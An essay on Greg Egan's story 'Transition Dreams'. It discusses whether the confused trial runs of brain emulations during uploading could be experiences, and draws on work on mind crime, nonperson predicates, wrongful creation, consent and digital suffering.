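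*Oneiric experiences* (Emmett, 1978) describes a related possibility, in which confused waking thoughts merely feel like memories of something earlier. Dennett's main point was that remembering a dream doesn't prove that the experience took place during sleep. The vividness of a dream doesn't prove it either, because a well-made false memory would also be vivid.

If he was right that ordinary dreams are memories with no experience behind them, a transition dream would be the reverse, since it is supposed to be an experience that leaves no memory. Alice's attempts to work out how long the dream lasts, and in which direction it runs, would also be pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) lists as a question for philosophers whether even ordinary dreams have duration, or whether memories of them arrive all at once on waking.

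There is now some evidence that at least a few dreams happen when they seem to. Walton mentions an experiment in which researchers asked lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, to solve problems such as eight minus six during REM sleep. The dreamers answered while still asleep, which is hard to explain if all dreaming comes later. Dennett's suggestion could still be true of other dreams.

Arguments about ordinary dreams don't transfer easily to uploads. Egan's use of the word "dream" is partly a metaphor, and the emulation in a late calibration trial would resemble a waking brain more than a sleeping one. Engineers could look for a response during the trial, as the sleep researchers did. If the emulation answered a question, or asked one, a functionalist would have evidence of experience whether or not the robot remembered it. But the dreams Bausch describes occur in a half-built map,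 which can't answer anything, so there would be no report at the time and no memory later.

### How could the dreamer tell?

A dreamer whose memories were intact might have one good clue that he was dreaming. If the scan was accurate, his last memory from before the dream would be of the anaesthetic, like Bausch's. If he remembers going under and now finds himself walking to an all-night supermarket, something has gone wrong since the scan, though he would still have to rule out having woken up as the robot. A calibration trial could provide a stranger clue. If the engineers played back a laboratory session from the spring to a mind that remembered going under in July, that mind would find itself back in the spring and have perhaps ten seconds to work out why.

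If he remembered booking the scan but not having it, he should probably suspect an ordinary dream first. Suppose, for illustration, that he books ten nights ahead and dreams for two hours a night. He then has 20 hours of ordinary dreams between the booking and the scan, compared with 2.8 hours for a thousand ten-second trials. If every hour counts equally, the odds are about seven to one that he is having an ordinary dream.

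Egan's narrator seems to be in this position. He remembers the interview, the walk and the collapse, but no anaesthetic. The orderly's claim that there is no payment on file helps him very little. He signed the contracts that day, so a gap in the records wouldn't be surprising if he were awake. If the payment really is missing, Gleisner has presumably not scanned him, and he can't be having a transition dream. So unless the orderly's claim is just part of the nightmare, it counts against the narrator's conclusion.

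The cotton dressings and the coils of light are much better evidence that he isn't awake in a normal hospital, but they would also fit an ordinary nightmare, or a brain short of oxygen after a heart attack. Even the orderly's lecture on transition dreams proves little, since a man who had heard about them that afternoon might well dream about them that night.

His strongest evidence is his discovery, when he checks his own past, that the garden and the supermarket disappeared long ago. But an ordinary dream can also rearrange a life like that. And once he can't trust his memory of where he lives, he can't trust his memory of the Gleisner Tower either, which is his only reason for thinking anyone was going to copy him.

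## Would making the copy wrong someone?

Egan's narrator worries about the dreams only for his own sake, and Bausch treats them as a side effect that a customer may or may not mind. Neither asks whether the company, Gleisner, would be wronging whoever has the dreams. If the customer has them, he has at least agreed to the procedure. If somebody else does, Gleisner creates that person for its own purposes, possibly terrifies him and then erases him, every time it sells a robot body.

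### Minds that nobody meant to make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of wrong "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of AI that far surpasses human abilities. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term describes an AI whose own thinking does moral harm, for example because it contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. Such an AI could do enormous harm without changing anything outside the computer.

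Eliezer Yudkowsky had already explained how this might happen by accident in a December 2008 blog post, *Nonperson Predicates*. An AI trying to predict a person will look for the most accurate model of them, which may be detailed enough to be a person itself. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reasons as the original. Because the AI would compare many models, it might create trillions of people "who die when they are disproven".

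Yudkowsky wanted a test that could rule this out before the AI ran a model. His nonperson predicate must return 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model isn't a person, while a 1 leaves the question open. Programmers could use several such tests, and a 0 from any one of them would be enough. A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, because it would never rule anything out. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests.

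Butnaru pointed out in an online comment that testing whether a model is a person must not involve committing mind crime. If the only way to find out is to run the model, running it may already have wronged a person by the time anyone knows the result. Bausch makes a very similar point to the narrator about predicting his dreams, but she is talking about what the dreams would contain. A company might be able to rule out dreams without knowing their content.

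Suppose a test clears any program that never lets one simulated neuron affect another. An engineer could apply it by reading the code. It would clear the software that traces nerve fibres through brain images, but it wouldn't clear a trial run of the whole emulation. A functionalist who thinks that experience requires neurons to act on one another could accept this test. Bausch couldn't, because it would clear the map-making that she believes causes dreams. So even a test this simple depends on a view of what consciousness requires. Yudkowsky expected this problem. He wrote that, in theory, people need to understand consciousness only well enough to recognise when it is absent, but he suspected that nobody could clear up only part of their confusion about it.

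The clinic would also need a stricter test than his. One commenter on the post suggested that persons might only be "coincidental containers" for whatever matters ethically, such as pleasure. A half-calibrated emulation might be far from being a person and still be in pain, and a test for personhood alone could miss that pain.

The story differs from Yudkowsky's example because the man asked for the copy and the company warned him. Also, Yudkowsky's AI runs its models to get predictions, while Gleisner gets nothing from the dreams and tries to keep the computation short. Calibration is closer to Yudkowsky's example, because engineers would run each trial to see whether it behaved like the client, and would discard it if it didn't.

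### Faulty emulations

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg considered the research that would lead up to a clinic like Gleisner's. Scientists would probably emulate animals first, and nobody knows what moral status an emulated animal would have. Sandberg proposed judging its treatment by analogy with the real animal. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he wrote that pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a living mouse's tail. Researchers would take this precaution before anyone had shown that the emulation can feel. By the same reasoning, they should treat a faulty emulation like an injured animal.

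Sandberg has been blunter about human emulations, saying "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. His remark suggests that only the early emulations would be harmed. But if every new client's emulation needs its own calibration, the harm would continue with each sale.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an emulation that goes through something very like a transition dream. In their imagined case, set in 2080, a company builds Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first, her processing is so disordered that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind works roughly as a human mind does in dreams or psychosis. By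 then she plausibly has sensations, emotions and thoughts, in a "fragmented and disjointed stream of consciousness". She becomes coherent only after about another million years.

Emma starts as an average of thousands of people and so resembles none of them. A client's emulation would start from one real brain and might need far less correction, perhaps hours of simulated time rather than the millions of years Emma needs. But the company would still be running a confused mind to produce a clear one.

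Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company might wrong Emma. Several, such as surveillance and unpaid labour, come from turning her into a safe and useful worker, and a clinic could easily avoid those. It would have more trouble avoiding wrongful creation. Emma's makers create her for their own ends, foresee that they will harm her, and know that most of the harm won't be for her benefit. Bradley and Saad note that someone can object to this without objecting to parenthood, because parents usually plan to love the child. A clinic would create a trial mind only to find out what was wrong with it.

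The company might answer that the harm is small compared with the decades of life the robot gains. Bradley and Saad reply that a benefit to one individual doesn't make up for a wrong done to another, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. If the dreamer is a separate subject, the robot's long life doesn't benefit him. If the dreamer and the robot are both continuations of the customer, the company has a better case, because the customer has a stake in both of them, though the branch that has all the pain still gets none of the benefit.

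It would be better to prevent the suffering. Engineers could watch for brain states that go with pain in humans and stop the emulation from entering them, or switch off its pain system. Bradley and Saad doubt that these methods would work well for Emma. Many of her states lie outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists might not recognise which ones are painful. Her makers also have more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering itself, and disabling her pain system could impair her.

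That last problem matters less for a ten-second trial, because the trial mind doesn't have to cope with ordinary life. The engineers could leave the pain circuits off except when testing them. They could also choose what a trial mind experiences. If calibration means replaying recordings from the client's past, the company could record the client listening to music and avoid anything unpleasant. But bad tuning could cause terror whatever the recording contained. Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine, and nobody would know which circuits to switch off to prevent them.

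### Can the customer consent for the dreamer?

If the customer will be the dreamer, he can agree to the dream much as a patient agrees to a painful operation. He gives up more than most patients do, because he can't change his mind halfway through and Bausch's colleagues can't tell if he is suffering. Still, people can accept serious risks to themselves in order to live longer.

If the dreamer is someone other than the customer, the customer is signing on behalf of a person who doesn't exist yet and who will bear the harm so that others can benefit. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) raises a milder version of the problem, in which researchers have a contract with the person they emulate. The emulation may later lose interest in the project, and it isn't clear that a contract it never signed should bind it.

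A defender of the clinic could point out that the dreamer may well remember deciding to be uploaded. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. One respondent wrote that "identity is as identity does" and that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would by definition stay enthusiastic. The respondent was discussing survival, but the remark also suggests that a trial mind would approve of its own creation.

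At best this is true of the final trials, because the early ones aren't faithful. And even a perfect copy of an enthusiast has the enthusiasm of a man who hasn't yet been through the dream. If he finds himself in a grave with earth falling on his face, he will react as the original would have, probably by begging somebody to stop.

Bradley and Saad also raise what they call a start-up problem, which is that nobody can get Emma's consent to the process that makes her able to consent. They think consent needs stronger evidence when a harmful procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a person gives a kidney to a stranger. A trial mind would be making that kind of sacrifice, but nobody could ask for its consent until the sacrifice had begun.

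Bausch's warning at least lets the customer refuse, but it gives him very little to weigh. A surgical patient usually learns what might go wrong and roughly how often, because earlier patients have told their doctors. No Gleisner customer has ever reported a transition dream, so later customers know no more about the dreams than the first one did. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug also face unknown risks, but doctors can watch them and stop the trial.

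A clinic that ran calibration trials could disclose more than Bausch does. It would know how many trials it expected to run, how long each would last, what input the emulation would receive and which neurons had fired in earlier clients' trials. It could tell a customer to expect a thousand ten-second runs of a quiet afternoon, but it couldn't tell him how they would feel. He could then make a much better informed decision, but he still wouldn't be consenting on the dreamer's behalf.

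### Is ending the dream a further harm?

According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some people who favour emulation believe any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that terminating it would be death. On that view, a clinic that deletes a thousand trials kills a thousand people to give one customer a new body. In Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an imagined critic asks about a similar case, deleting an emulated brain's file, and puts the word "murder" in quotation marks.

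Philosophers often say that death is bad because of what it takes away. Bradley and Saad observe that on this account an emulation might lose far more than a human does, since it could have lived indefinitely. This seems to overstate the loss in a late calibration trial. If the trial is almost identical to the finished emulation, the robot will have nearly all of the trial's memories and carry out nearly all of its plans. The trial loses ten seconds that the robot won't remember. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than identity will see this as much less serious than an ordinary death, though someone who thinks each branch is a separate person won't be reassured.

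An early trial is different, because no later version will carry on its confused thoughts. If it is suffering, ending it may be a kindness. Bradley and Saad consider this the company's most promising defence against the charge of wrongful destruction, but they point out that a company using it would concede the other charge, because it would be admitting that it made its creations miserable.

The clinic could save each trial instead of deleting it. A stored file doesn't run, so on most views it feels nothing, and somebody might later repair it and let it continue. Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommended in 2022 that developers of advanced AI systems keep enough information to reconstruct them later. Bradley and Saad are doubtful about backups of Emma, because backups may reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation, and someone has to decide when to make one and what will happen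 to it. Keeping a thousand damaged versions of every customer would make sense for a clinic only if somebody could offer them good lives, which would be difficult because most versions of a customer would want the same house and spouse.

### Do such brief, confused experiences count?

A few seconds of muddled experience might hardly matter. Much of what makes it wrong to mistreat people depends on abilities that an early trial lacks, since it has no settled plans to frustrate and perhaps no beliefs to manipulate. Ordinary nightmares are also brief and confused, and nobody thinks parents wrong their children by letting them sleep.

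This is a good reply to some of the charges. It is hard to see how anyone could deceive or exploit a mind that can't hold a thought for ten seconds, and such a mind has little future to lose. But pain doesn't require a plan or a coherent life story, as Williams's example of the tortured captive suggests, and confusion is part of what makes some states, such as panic, bad. Children also wake from their nightmares and can be comforted.

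The small scale of each trial is also a poor guide to the total. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) gives a simple formula for the risk:

net suffering risk = p(C) × n × d

Here p(C) is the probability that systems of a given type are conscious, n is the number of such systems, and d is how much each might suffer. Take a thousand ten-second trials per customer and suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that they are conscious, and that all of them would be painful if they were. The expected amount of pain is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, per customer, and about 32 years for a million customers.

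Seventeen minutes of pain is little to endure for decades of life, and many people would accept it for themselves, but they may not be entitled to impose it on someone else. We can't use the formula to decide whether they are, because it adds up suffering without regard to who suffers or who benefits.

It can also prove too much, because if every computation has some tiny chance of being conscious, a large enough n makes any of them look terrible, including the copying of files and the movement of air molecules that the orderly describes. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* avoids this by calling for moral consideration only when the chance of consciousness is non-negligible. Late trial runs of a human brain would surely pass that threshold for anyone who takes functionalism seriously. The case for including the map-making is much weaker, so a clinic could reasonably leave it unchanged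 and focus on making trial runs fewer, shorter and less unpleasant.

### Egan's own worry

In an interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, published in the online magazine *noise!* in January 1998, Egan said he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist within his lifetime, perhaps first as a complete simulation of a lizard. He worried that people might create it before they knew they had, and put it through "a lot of suffering without even realising it". He said it would be a horrible irony if scientists phased out animal experiments in favour of simulations that suffered as much as any lab rat. He thought this was a very long way off, but ultimately a serious issue. Sandberg raised the same concern about an emulated mouse sixteen years later.

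Egan didn't mention "Transition Dreams" in the interview. Bausch knows about the dreams and sells the procedure anyway, which isn't quite what Egan feared. The shopkeeper's story is a better match, because he was already living as a Copy when he heard the rumours about dreams.

In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford, Egan described an email from a transhumanist who thought it criminal that not every intelligent person was working on uploading, and who blamed those who failed to hasten it for every death in the meantime. Egan called the attitude "stupendously naive" because he thought sudden uploading would cause violent social upheaval. The transhumanist's argument could also excuse almost any number of painful trials. Bradley and Saad's objection applies more directly to those trials. They think claims of this kind deserve scepticism by default, because people have often justified atrocities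 against outsiders by the benefits to their own group.

Few writers on uploading or digital suffering seem to cite "Transition Dreams" by name. Walton's essay on dreams does, and so does *Greg Egan is awesome*, a Mozilla blog post. The blogger, who had just read the story and already believed that minds could be digitised, said it "kinda creeped me out" and thought it showed how strange and spooky the consequences might be. Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention the story. Bausch had made a similar point about prediction fifteen years earlier, but the resemblance is no evidence that Yudkowsky got the idea from Egan.
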